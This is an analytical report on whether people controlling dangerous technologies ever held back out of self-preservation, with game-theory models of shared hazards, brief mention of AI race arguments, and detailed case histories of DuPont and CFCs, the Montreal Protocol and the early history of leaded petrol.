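# When have elites restrained a dangerous technology purely out of self-preservation?

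## What counts as restraint from self-preservation

People who control a dangerous technology can often be harmed by it themselves. The directors of a chemical company breathe the same air as its customers, a president works in a city that enemy missiles would hit early in a nuclear war, and a biologist who makes a new pathogen is closer to it than anyone else. The question is whether the danger to themselves ever made such people hold back, and whether they did so before a law, a lawsuit, a rival or an angry public left them little choice. The best-known cases are CFCs (the refrigerant and spray-can gases that thinned the ozone layer), leaded petrol, cigarettes, asbestos and biological weapons. The same question applies to nuclear weapons, early firearms and advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

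Self-preservation gives leaders a reason to restrain a technology only if it endangers them personally. Many people assume that nobody powerful would go on with something that could kill them too. In June 2023, Fortune (2023) quoted Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, as saying that if you realise an AI system is unsafe, "you just don't build it". Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, reportedly made a similar argument in 1892, when he told the Austrian pacifist Bertha von Suttner that his factories might end war sooner than her congresses. *Alfred Bernhard Nobel and the Peace Prize* (Peter Nobel, 2001) reports that he expected civilised nations to recoil from war once two army corps could annihilate each other in a second. His reasoning overlooks that this would kill the soldiers and not the leaders who sent them.

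People in charge may continue developing a dangerous technology even when it threatens them too. Many AI executives have said publicly that their own technology could kill every human alive. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to a book that predicts human extinction from AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, addresses the objection "If everyone dies, they die too" with two partial explanations. An engineer may expect the worst but think that the outcome hardly depends on him, while he gets the salary and status either way. Inventors also misjudge their own inventions. For example, the Austrian rocket pioneer Max Valier died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded. *Facing AI extinction* (2023), an essay in New Scientist, suggests that many people might knowingly accept a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone for a 99 per cent chance of phenomenal wealth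 and power. These are claims about how people behave, so they can be tested against past cases.

### The terms

*Elite* here means the people with the power to start, continue or stop a technology, such as company directors, heads of state and their advisers, and leading scientists. The term covers a board that can close a factory, but not a foreman who breathes the fumes there all day.

*Restraint* means stopping, delaying or limiting a technology that one could have kept using or selling. A firm shows restraint if it withdraws a profitable solvent, but not if it drops one that nobody buys. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) uses the word more narrowly, for a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely from development or at least from deployment. The wider definition also includes a laboratory that pauses for six months and then resumes under new rules.

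Self-preservation can be bodily or positional. *Bodily self-preservation* is protecting one's own or one's family's life and health, as when a director shuts a plant because her children drink from the river downstream. *Positional self-preservation* is protecting one's firm, wealth, office or rank, as when a king bans a cheap weapon because any subject could use it to overthrow him.

*Outside pressure* covers laws in force or credibly threatened, lawsuits, treaties, boycotts, press campaigns and lost customers. A firm that changes its recipe a month after a regulator proposes a ban has faced outside pressure. *Unaided restraint* begins from self-preservation when outside pressure is absent or too weak to explain it. The director with children downstream qualifies if she shuts the plant before any inspector or journalist knows of the leak.

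Positional self-preservation and outside pressure can be hard to tell apart. A company that stops selling a product because it expects to lose in court is protecting its wealth, but the threat comes from the court, so the restraint depends on outside pressure. The king's case is different because the weapon itself threatens his throne.

Two more terms describe the circumstances of the decision. *Insulation* is anything that protects decision-makers from the harm, or that they believe protects them, such as distance, wealth, shelters or vaccines. Time can also insulate them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the example of climate change, where the harm from what today's old and rich people consume will fall mainly on the young and on the poor of the future. A *substitute* is another product or method that gives the same decision-makers much of the same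 benefit, such as a second solvent that the same factory can make and sell.

### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to a chemical company, a government and a laboratory.

1. Did the danger reach the decision-makers themselves? It may have threatened their bodies and families, or their firm and office. Insulation belongs under this question.
2. Did they know? What matters is what they believed on the day, which may differ from what scientists later established.
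3. What outside pressure existed on the date they acted? A law passed two years afterwards does not count, but a bill already before parliament does.
4. Did they have a substitute?
5. What did they do? Stopping, delaying and limiting all count as restraint, and a promise to stop does not.

A case counts as unaided restraint when the technology endangered the decision-makers themselves, they knew it, outside pressure was weak or missing, and they held back because of that danger. If they knew, felt no pressure and carried on, the case counts against the assumption that nobody would knowingly take such a risk. If they did not know, the case cannot test whether self-preservation leads to restraint, however many people died. A case still counts if a substitute was available, but it is weaker evidence because the decision-makers had little to give up.

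The second question needs care when applied to governments. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, a comparison of the ozone and climate treaties, Cass Sunstein explains American policy by the costs and benefits that officials perceived at the time, without vouching for the figures. Those perceptions are the right evidence for judging motives. But Sunstein cautions that nations are not individual people, and that their decisions do not always reflect the interests of their citizens. A government that shields its population from a hazard has acted from national self-interest, but showing that the president feared for his own health requires separate evidence.

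### Why "purely" is hard to prove

Suppose a director withdraws a toxic product. She may fear for her lungs, fear a lawsuit, pity her workers and have noticed that sales were falling. All four motives favor the same decision, and the historian sees the decision rather than the motives. Nobody, perhaps not even the director, can show that she acted from only one of them. The historian can still make the more modest claim that outside pressure was too weak to explain what she did, and that she gave her own safety as a reason when she had nothing to gain by saying so.

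Maas met this difficulty in a survey of abandoned technologies, from nuclear-powered aircraft to radiological weapons. In some cases the people in charge seem to have thought the technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant. In others, political instability, infighting or diplomatic haggling drove the decision. Maas finds genuine concern over risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure in only a few cases. Under the definitions above, treaties and public pressure count as outside pressure, so the cases of self-preservation must be fewer still.

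Companies make the work harder because they describe their motives flatteringly and their options selectively. *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005), a history of leaded petrol, found that executives falsely claimed there was no alternative to it in order to protect their profits. Anyone who believed them would answer the fourth question wrongly. The scientific literature of the period can also mislead. The leading American public health journal once ran an unsigned editorial saying leaded petrol posed no threat to public health. According to the Milbank Memorial Fund's *Manipulating Science, Manipulating Us*, the man who wrote it was an undisclosed consultant to the petrol and car companies and kept them informed as he wrote.

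The best evidence of motive is what people wrote when they did not expect the public to read it, such as internal memoranda, minutes and diaries. Someone who writes a memorandum to warn colleagues about a poison has a practical purpose and little reason to pose. But people can also flatter themselves in private. Alfred Nobel bought the Bofors gun factory in 1894, yet he wrote to a friend that he wished other arms producers in hell. Peter Nobel concludes that Alfred saw his own motives as an inventor's and so as different from theirs.

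The order of events is harder to misrepresent than a motive. If a company stopped in March and no regulator took an interest until June, the regulator did not cause the halt, unless the company expected the inquiry. If the regulator took an interest first, the company's later claim that it stopped for reasons of conscience is weak evidence.

### When many producers share the danger

Self-preservation is simplest as a motive for restraint when a person's own choice determines whether they are harmed. A *shared hazard*, by contrast, is a danger to which many producers contribute, so one who stops alone removes only part of it. Pollution is the standard example. Each producer bears the full cost of stopping but gets only a small share of the benefit, while the rest goes to everyone else.

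The result can be a trap that game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. In the story behind the name, as told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, they go to prison with early parole, and if both stay silent, they get token sentences on a firearms charge. Each robber is better off confessing whatever the other does, so both confess and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

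The same arithmetic applies to company directors. In this example, ten companies produce equal amounts of a chemical, and their combined production gives each of their ten directors a 1 per cent risk of death. A director who stops alone cuts that risk by a tenth, or 0.1 percentage points. Each director values avoiding the whole risk at $1 million, so the reduction is worth $100,000 to them. Stopping costs each director $500,000. The table shows how one director fares compared with everyone continuing production.

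| Other directors who stop | This director carries on | This director stops too |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | –$400,000 |
| Five | +$500,000 | +$100,000 |
| All nine | +$900,000 | +$500,000 |

In every row, a director is $400,000 better off carrying on than stopping. Ten directors who reason this way all carry on and gain nothing, although each would be $500,000 better off if they all stopped. They are not reckless or ignorant, and they value their own lives highly, since $1 million for one percentage point of risk implies $100 million for a life. Fear alone would make a single director stop only if he valued the full percentage point at more than $5 million.

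The cost of stopping matters just as much. If a substitute brings it below $100,000, every director stops without waiting for the others. The number of producers matters too. A sole producer would stop, paying $500,000 to escape the whole risk. With two producers, each would just break even by stopping alone. In an eighteenth-century passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Hume wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows that if he fails the project fails, but a thousand people cannot, because each looks for a pretext to leave the expense to the rest.

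Not all ten directors have to act, either. An earlier edition of *The Free Rider Problem* pointed out that a smaller group may gain even if only its own members contribute. Here six directors are enough, since each gets $600,000 worth of safety for $500,000. But the four who carry on get the same safety for nothing, and any of the six would be $400,000 better off by leaving the pact. Thomas Hobbes's remedy for such situations was a sovereign who punishes defectors. A fine of more than $400,000 on anyone who carries on would make stopping the better choice for all ten. Directors who fear for their lives may therefore have good reason to ask for a law. If they then stop because of it, they have acted from self-preservation, but with the help of a law.

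Real producers also meet year after year, so they can reward and punish one another. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play the game a hundred times, and the players did not always defect.

Some shared hazards are not prisoner's dilemmas. By Sunstein's account, the United States stood to lose so much from a thinner ozone layer that it would have been better off cutting its own CFCs even if no other country had joined in. Another exception arises when any one producer can cause the whole disaster. If a single running factory in the example brought the full 1 per cent risk, a director whose nine rivals carried on would gain nothing by stopping. But if all nine had stopped, he would stop too, because removing the entire risk is worth $1 million to him and costs $500,000. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which everyone carrying on and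 everyone stopping are both stable outcomes.

Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that a race to build superintelligent AI may have this form. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, supposes a 50 per cent chance of extinction if one country builds it alone, 60 per cent if its rival gets there first, and 10 per cent if both go slowly. A country that expects its rival to rush has reason to rush too, but one that expects its rival to wait would add 40 percentage points of extinction risk by rushing, and may well prefer to wait. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) takes the extreme case, in which building the machine is certain to destroy everyone, so nobody has a reason to build it, whatever the others do. Both arguments depend on the players believing in the danger, and Carlsmith grants that a player who thinks the risk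 isn't real will rush regardless.

### Cases that left no record

The famous cases are famous because harm was done. Thousands of people fell ill, and lawyers obtained company files that historians could then study. A director who dropped a project after a frightening test result may have left only one memorandum, which has since been thrown away. If the makers of a hundred dangerous products quietly abandoned ninety of them out of fear and sold the other ten, a historian who studied only the notorious products would find no examples of restraint.

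Maas describes the same bias in the history of technology generally. Unbuilt devices become obscure footnotes, some abandoned projects never entered the public record, and later observers tend to assume that whatever nobody built could never have worked. Grace jokingly offers sand as an extreme example, since the whole world manages to eat hardly any of it because almost nobody wants to. Similarly, when self-preservation deters everyone from building a technology, no product appears and there is no case to study.

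This doesn't justify assuming that many directors held back out of fear without leaving a record. Most abandoned projects probably ended because they cost too much or people lost interest, and a company that gave up a profitable product for safety's sake would have had every reason to advertise it. Even so, a count limited to CFCs, leaded petrol, cigarettes, asbestos and biological weapons would lean towards failures of restraint, because most of them became well known through the harm they did or threatened to do. A fairer count also needs technologies that decision-makers limited before a disaster, or that threatened them in some other way. This report therefore includes nuclear weapons, two pauses by biologists, weapons that endangered rulers, and the companies now building advanced AI. Earlier collections fill only part of the gap, since one of them, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological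 Temptations Project*, looks for cases where the harm would not directly affect the people holding back. The wider set reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because every case in it also left a record.

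## CFCs and the ozone layer

Early refrigerators used gases that could catch fire or poison the household. In the 1920s, a team led by the engineer Thomas Midgley at a General Motors laboratory found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could replace these gases without either danger and cost little to make. The chemical company DuPont sold CFCs under the name Freon, and manufacturers later used them to propel aerosol sprays, blow insulating foam and clean electronic parts.

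CFCs are safe to handle because they react with hardly anything, but for the same reason they don't break down in the lower air. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, a history of DuPont's policy on the gases, describe how scientists came to see the danger. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured CFCs in the atmosphere and found that nearly all of those ever released, about a billion pounds, were still there. Two chemists in California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, then asked where the gases would end up. In 1974 they proposed that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. Each chlorine atom attacks ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms to the molecule, in two steps:

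Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then loses it to a free oxygen atom. Both steps produce ordinary oxygen and the chlorine ends up unchanged, so one chlorine atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules.

Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, and more exposure to that light causes more skin cancer and cataracts. Sunstein cites a 1971 estimate that losing 1 per cent of the ozone would cause 7,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year. Rich people depended on the same ozone layer as everyone else. The cancer risk falls mainly on light-skinned people, so a white executive at DuPont's headquarters in Delaware was at greater risk of skin cancer than most of humanity.

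A director could partly protect himself by staying indoors, wearing a hat and seeing a good dermatologist. His age protected him more, because scientists at first expected ozone to decline slowly. In the figures that American officials used in the 1980s, ozone loss without controls reached 15.7 per cent in 2050 and 50 per cent in 2100. A director aged 60 in 1987 would have been 123 in 2050. But his grandchildren would have been alive then, and protecting them also counts as bodily self-preservation.

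### DuPont's promise

In the mid-1970s DuPont owned more than half of America's capacity to make CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. Its officials responded to the new theory by pledging to stop production "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". CFCs would be a model case of unaided restraint if DuPont's directors had stopped production out of fear for themselves or their families, before anyone forced them to.

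DuPont did not yet consider the research credible. It joined other producers in putting $3–5 million into academic studies, and it asked Congress and the regulators to wait two or three years for the results. A spokesman warned that industries tied to CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the economy and employed over 200,000 Americans.

Customers acted first. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other brands followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and legislators in a dozen states introduced bills to regulate the gases. American shoppers' demand for aerosol sprays fell by more than half. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs in all but essential sprays.

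The shoppers who gave up spray cans probably came closer than anyone else in this history to acting out of fear for their own safety. Sunstein thinks they did so because they could easily picture skin cancer and do without the cans. But shoppers don't decide what a chemical company makes, so they were not an elite, and their choices put outside pressure on DuPont.

The ban left American producers with more factories than they needed and, according to Maxwell and Briscoe, made them lose about a fifth of the world market. CFC prices, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat for more than a decade. European companies kept selling CFCs for sprays because their governments had refused to follow the American example.

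In 1980, after the National Academy of Sciences predicted that the world would lose 16 per cent of its ozone, the EPA proposed to regulate the other uses of CFCs and eventually ban them. DuPont helped found a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the rules. In 1982 and 1983 the Academy lowered its forecast to between 2 and 4 per cent, which weakened the scientific case for regulation. The Reagan administration was reluctant to impose new rules, and the public had lost interest once CFCs were gone from most sprays.

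In the early 1980s DuPont stopped searching for CFC substitutes, on which it had been spending $3–4 million a year. Its scientists had found several candidates, but all were too toxic or too expensive. Richard Heckert, later the company's chairman, wrote that substitutes "could never hope to compete" because they cost more. Customers would not pay extra while CFCs remained on sale.

These years are the closest DuPont's history comes to a clean test of self-preservation as a motive. Outside pressure was weak, the danger was unresolved and there was no cheap substitute. Directors who worried about their own families could have continued the research as insurance, at a trivial cost for a company of that size, but they stopped it to save money. However, the best estimates of the danger had just fallen by three-quarters or more, so they had reason to think it was small. That makes the episode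 weaker evidence than if they had known what scientists learned in 1985.

### From opposition to a phase-out

In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Ozone there had fallen by 40 per cent since 1957. No model had predicted a loss so fast or so large, and scientists disagreed about whether CFCs or some natural process had caused it.

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, calculated what would happen if CFC production kept growing by several per cent a year. They found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Their internal assessment recommended that production stay at its existing level, and senior managers agreed. In September DuPont announced that it supported international limits.

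Maxwell and Briscoe show that the commercial case had also changed. The two main CFCs had become cheap commodities that earned little. Their substitutes would be speciality chemicals that only a few large companies had the skill and capital to make, and DuPont expected them to sell for 5 to 10 times the price. Buyers could afford the increase because CFCs were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, but they would pay it only if governments made CFCs unavailable.

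A national law would not have been enough for DuPont. The company had about 27 per cent of the world CFC market in 1985, and if it alone had stopped making CFCs, its rivals could have taken its customers, with little benefit to the ozone layer. American rules that left European factories running would have repeated the losses of the 1970s. Steed and Kevin Fay, head of the Alliance, believed that such rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. DuPont therefore had two selfish reasons to want a treaty, which would create a market for the substitutes and bind its competitors.

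In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their CFCs by the end of the 1990s. DuPont supported the treaty but was in no hurry to go further. Its officials had wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted ten. In February 1988, a group of senators wrote to remind the company of its old pledge and urge it to stop making CFCs. DuPont refused, saying that the science did not justify dramatic cuts and that severe ones would be irresponsible.

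On 15 March 1988 a scientific group, the Ozone Trends Panel, reported that the ozone layer over the northern hemisphere had already thinned by 1.7 to 3 per cent over the year and by up to 6 per cent in winter. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely.

DuPont stood to lose little money by ending CFC production. CFCs brought in about $600 million a year, roughly 2 per cent of the company's sales. In its environmental report for 1992, DuPont wrote that an end to production "would have no meaningful impact on our financial results". Even so, it was still making CFCs in 1995, though it had cut production by 75 per cent from the 1986 level. It said that customers and the American government had asked it to continue.

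### Did DuPont follow the science?

DuPont's leaders said they had acted on evidence alone. Heckert recalled that the company "didn't hesitate to act" as soon as hard evidence appeared. Dwight Bedsole, a DuPont official, told Congress that nobody had mentioned the financial consequences during the week of the decision. The timing partly supports this account. McFarland was the only industry member of the Ozone Trends Panel, and as soon as the panel published, he and Steed recommended cutting production. DuPont had also cancelled its research in the early 1980s after the forecasts changed.

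Maxwell and Briscoe reply that DuPont had in effect made the decision two years earlier, when it turned towards substitutes. By March 1988 nobody needed to discuss the money, because the company already knew its future was not in CFCs. Its officials also knew the panel's findings would bring forward the legal deadlines. Malloy, the vice-president for external affairs, argued that another producer would withdraw first if DuPont didn't, and he wanted DuPont to have the credit. A manager at the British producer ICI found the announcement unremarkable, since CFCs were clearly on their way out.

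Two other facts count against DuPont's version. First, in 1980 the country's leading scientific body predicted a 16 per cent loss of ozone, four times the upper figure it gave a few years later, and DuPont responded by organising a lobby. If the science governed the company's policy, the higher forecast should have moved it towards restraint. Second, DuPont told governments after 1986 it could produce substitutes, but its research spending on them, as a share of sales, stayed at less than half the company's average for research. It reached the average only in 1988, once the treaty had guaranteed a market.

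The 1970s pledge was also useful to DuPont, whether or not the company meant to honour it. It gave regulators a reason to wait and let DuPont judge which evidence was credible.

Steed and McFarland seem to have believed their models, and a company can want both to prevent harm and to make money. But their advice prevailed when it had become profitable to follow. The plan met setbacks after the decision. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning instead of waiting for DuPont's products, and Congress taxed the windfall profits on CFCs and set limits on some of the substitutes. But the managers' motives have to be judged by what they expected in 1986.

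The strongest hint that DuPont's executives feared for their own safety is the timing of the company's decision in March 1988. DuPont had asked for limits on CFCs after the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole. It promised a full phase-out within nine days of learning that ozone was also being lost over the northern hemisphere, where its executives lived. But the northern data were also the best evidence yet that the damage was global, which is enough to explain the haste. DuPont officials helped Maxwell and Briscoe with their study, and nobody in it mentions a personal fear. The study does document DuPont acting to protect its position, but the threat of legislation, the low cost of restraint and the prospect of a lucrative substitute also contributed.

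### Why the United States wanted a treaty

While DuPont was planning its new market, President Reagan's cabinet was fighting over the treaty. The State Department and the EPA wanted deep cuts. Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, led the opponents, who questioned the science and feared for the economy. They would accept a freeze and perhaps a 20 per cent cut, but not a second cut of 30 per cent.

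In May 1987 the Council of Economic Advisers, the president's economists, compared the costs and benefits of limiting CFCs. The National Security Archive (2024), a research institute in Washington that collects declassified documents, published their memorandum for the first time. The economists calculated that a freeze followed by a 20 per cent cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, and that its benefits would be about 100 times its costs. Their estimate of the benefits left out cataracts, non-fatal skin cancers and everything unrelated to health. The further 30 per cent cut would save another 78,700 lives, only about 7 per cent of the total, but the economists judged that it was also worth the money. Their support was influential because they had started out as sceptics.

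Sunstein's case that the United States could have acted alone rests on estimates by the EPA.

| Expected result | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the United States, 1985 dollars | – | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Cost to the United States | – | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

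Acting alone would have brought the United States benefits worth about 65 times its costs, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma. It still had good reason to want other countries to join, because their participation would raise its benefit by $2,202 billion at no extra cost. Without them, American action would have made almost no difference to the ozone layer by 2100, because their emissions would have grown.

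The estimates were rough. The EPA's figures assumed more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165 if nobody acted, a number that depends on guesses about the economy, medicine and sunbathing habits of future generations. But no systematic study available in the late 1980s found the treaty to be against the country's interest, and that matters more for explaining the decision.

The 1997 Kyoto climate treaty makes a useful comparison. Prominent studies suggested that it would cost the United States far more than it gained, even if every party complied. American companies fought the treaty, and the Senate opposed it by 95 votes to none. European governments were bolder than the United States on climate, but they had been more cautious on CFCs. Britain, France and Italy resisted deep cuts in the 1980s. Britain's ICI was one of the world's largest CFC producers, and CFC exports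 mattered to the country's foreign earnings. Sunstein concludes that each side followed its view of its own costs and benefits.

The European resistance also suggests that fear for their own health did not decide how elites responded. British ministers and ICI's directors were as vulnerable to ultraviolet light as their American counterparts, yet the two countries reacted differently. ICI stopped resisting only after it, too, saw the commercial opportunity in substitutes.

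Exposure may have had more influence in poorer countries. Sunstein suggests that nations with mostly dark-skinned populations had less to gain from the treaty. Poorer countries also pointed out that rich countries had caused nearly all of the damage. They joined on easier terms, with a ten-year delay and funding for the change. The richer members are still paying. In November 2026, the parties agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027–2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty.

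The American calculations are weak evidence about whether officials feared for themselves, because the deaths in them were those of ordinary Americans, most of them in the distant future. The economist Stephen DeCanio, whose work Sunstein discusses, noted that officials had chosen a low discount rate, giving lives saved decades later almost as much weight as lives saved immediately. An official who thought only of himself would have had no reason to do that.

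Officials were also under pressure. In 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask Reagan for an immediate freeze, a prompt cut of at least half and the virtual elimination of ozone-depleting chemicals. George Shultz, the secretary of state, wrote to the attorney general, Edwin Meese, that a retreat would damage the country's credibility abroad, cause a political backlash at home and lead to "unilateral U.S. controls". According to the National Security Archive, without a treaty the courts would probably have forced the EPA to impose cuts on American companies alone. Shultz could therefore present the treaty to an administration that disliked regulation as less painful than unilateral controls.

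### Reagan's skin cancer

Surgeons removed skin cancers from Reagan in 1985 and 1987, and a popular explanation for his support of the treaty is that he had suffered from the disease himself. If so, he would be a rare example of a head of state who restrained a technology out of concern for his own body. A National Security Archive note records the surgeries and says that some scholars "speculate" about a connection with the treaty, but it cites no document in which Reagan or anyone close to him made the connection.

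On 18 June 1987 Reagan heard both sides of his cabinet and wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." On 24 June he initialled every option that the State Department and the EPA supported, which surprised even insiders. He wrote nothing that explains what changed his mind in those six days, and the Archive calls it "something of a mystery".

Several other explanations are possible. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, credited Shultz's interventions behind the scenes. On the evening of the meeting, Shultz's deputy, John Whitehead, sent the White House a short letter setting out the case for each option. The economists' memorandum must have helped. Reagan was also politically weak that month, with Congress holding daily hearings on the Iran-Contra affair (his administration's secret arms sales to Iran). A successful treaty offered him some good news.

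The dates do not support the idea that cancer led Reagan to his choice. He had his first operation almost two years before he wrote in his diary that he had no answer. The 1987 operation took place on 31 July, five weeks after he made his choice. When he wrote about the finished agreement in September, he called it historic and did not mention his health.

The treaty would also have done little to protect his own skin, since he was 76 and most of the harm it prevented lay decades ahead. His illness could have made skin cancer more real to him than it was to Hodel. That is plausible, but his motive would then have been sympathy more than self-preservation. Without a letter, a diary entry or a witness to support it, the story remains a guess and cannot count as a case of restraint out of fear for his own health.

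### The treaty since 1987

The parties tightened the Montreal Protocol several times, and in 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000. President George Bush later brought the American deadline forward to the end of 1995, after DuPont encouraged the EPA to move faster. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's members have now phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The EPA has estimated that the treaty will prevent about 2.3 million skin-cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

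The ozone layer is recovering, though unevenly from year to year. The UN's weather agency, WMO (2026), ranked the 2025 Antarctic hole among the smallest in decades. The missing ozone peaked at 36.7 million tons, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The American weather and ocean agency, NOAA (2026), attributed this to unusual winds around the South Pole, which enlarged the region of very cold air where ozone breaks down fastest. The hole would have been even larger if the air had held as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000. In November 2026 NOAA still expected the ozone layer to recover later this century. The UN's 2022 assessment, cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025), projected that if policies stayed in place, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about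 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The UN has since issued the executive summary of a newer assessment, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

Chemical companies still have an exemption to use ozone-depleting substances as raw materials for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that emissions from this use are slowing the ozone layer's recovery.

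Methyl bromide took longer to phase out than CFCs. Farmers inject this gas into the soil before planting to kill worms, fungi and weeds, and exporters fumigate timber and crops with it. Atom for atom, its bromine destroys far more ozone than chlorine does. Governments added it to the treaty in 1992, and rich countries agreed to give it up by 2005, nine years after their deadline for CFCs. Growers could still apply for exemptions after that if they had no practical alternative, and American strawberry farmers relied on them for another decade. Fumigation to keep pests out of international trade remains exempt. Ozone loss from methyl bromide threatened the same people as ozone loss from CFCs, including the officials who granted the exemptions. But governments let growers keep using it because the growers had no replacement that they considered as cheap and effective.

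## Leaded petrol

CFCs threatened their makers' families with harm decades away, but leaded petrol harmed people much sooner because anyone who lived near traffic breathed its exhaust. Three American companies developed it: General Motors (GM), Standard Oil of New Jersey, and DuPont, which owned a large share of GM and made most of the lead additive. Their directors and the directors' children lived among cars like everyone else, so the case tests whether exposure alone is enough to make people hold back.

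A petrol engine squeezes fuel and air together before a spark lights them. Squeezing them harder gets more power from each gallon, but it made the petrol of the 1910s burn so violently that it could wreck the engine. Engineers called the noise this made knock. On 9 December 1921 Thomas Midgley, the GM engineer who later led the work on CFCs, tested a colourless liquid called tetraethyl lead. Two or three grams in a gallon of petrol stopped the knock and cost about a penny.

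The lead also coated the spark plugs, so the makers added a bromine compound to clear it out through the exhaust. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* (Chen, Gazze and colleagues, 2025) describes how the lead then enters the body. People inhale it, or swallow it after it settles on soil and food. It circulates in the blood for about 38 days, and then the bones store it and may release it years later, for example during pregnancy. Lead disrupts many organs by taking the place of calcium, and it passes easily into the brain. Young children are most at risk because they put dusty hands in their mouths and absorb more of the lead they swallow. Small amounts usually cause no symptoms at first, but researchers have linked them to lower intelligence and worse results at school.

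### The inventor's own poisoning

The dangers of the pure additive were clear from the start. *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* (Kovarik 1994) draws on papers from Midgley's office that became public only in 1991. In 1922 scientists at Harvard, Yale, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Potsdam wrote to warn Midgley. The chemist in Potsdam, who had worked with tetraethyl lead for years, called it "a creeping and malicious poison" that had killed a senior colleague. That autumn the US Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked Pierre du Pont whether tetraethyl lead would endanger the public. Midgley replied that the company had considered the problem very seriously but had no experimental data.

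By then Midgley was ill himself. He and three colleagues had digestive trouble, low blood pressure and low body temperature from handling the additive. In January 1923 he turned down three invitations to speak because the additive had affected his lungs and he needed fresh air. While recovering in Miami, he wrote to an oil engineer that leaded petrol could hardly poison the public, because it stung the skin and so nobody would keep getting it on their hands. He thought the exhaust contained too little lead to matter. He was more concerned that competitors and "fanatical health cranks" might bring about new laws.

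Midgley's case comes close to a pure test of bodily self-preservation. He knew what had made him ill, and he went back to promoting the same product, which no law prevented. His illness may even have reassured him, because it came from the concentrated liquid and he got better when he stayed away from it, so he could think of lead poisoning as a laboratory hazard. In December 1922 he told a Cornell chemist that a year's work with the additive might give some of his men mild painter's colic, the stomach cramps that lead causes, and that this was "nothing to worry about".

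Midgley also knew that alcohol and benzene stopped knock, though they had to make up a tenth or more of the fuel. In October 1921 he drove a car from Dayton to Indianapolis on petrol containing 30 per cent alcohol. Prohibition made alcohol hard to obtain, and his colleagues doubted that farms could grow enough crops to replace petrol entirely. But a blend needed far less alcohol, and oil companies were already selling petrol mixed with benzene. GM expected to earn more from lead. In March 1923 Midgley told his superior, Charles Kettering, GM's head of research, that they could count on at least a fifth of American petrol sales, at three cents a gallon before costs.

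### Deaths at three factories

Factory workers handled the pure additive, which was diluted about a thousand times before motorists bought it. The first death was in September 1923 at DuPont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey. Two GM workers died in Dayton, Ohio, the following spring. Three more men died at Deepwater later in 1924, after DuPont increased production. Workers there called the plant the House of Butterflies because the poison made them hallucinate flying insects.

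Standard Oil took less than three months to design and build its own plant at Bayway, New Jersey. DuPont engineers who visited in September 1924 saw workers open the reaction vessel between stages, which released the fumes, and scrape out the leaded sludge with shovels. Standard Oil's managers dismissed the engineers' warnings. Kettering and Midgley wanted DuPont to adopt Standard Oil's process to speed up production, but W. F. Harrington, DuPont's technical director, refused because he thought it too dangerous. DuPont built an enclosed version instead, but four more men died there early in 1925. Harrington's refusal was a limited restraint, since it delayed extra production, but he was protecting his workers rather than himself.

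In October 1924, workers at Bayway became delirious and violent. Five died and 44 others went to hospital. Kovarik's figures for the three plants add up to at least 15 deaths by the spring of 1925. An internal DuPont history later put the total at 17.

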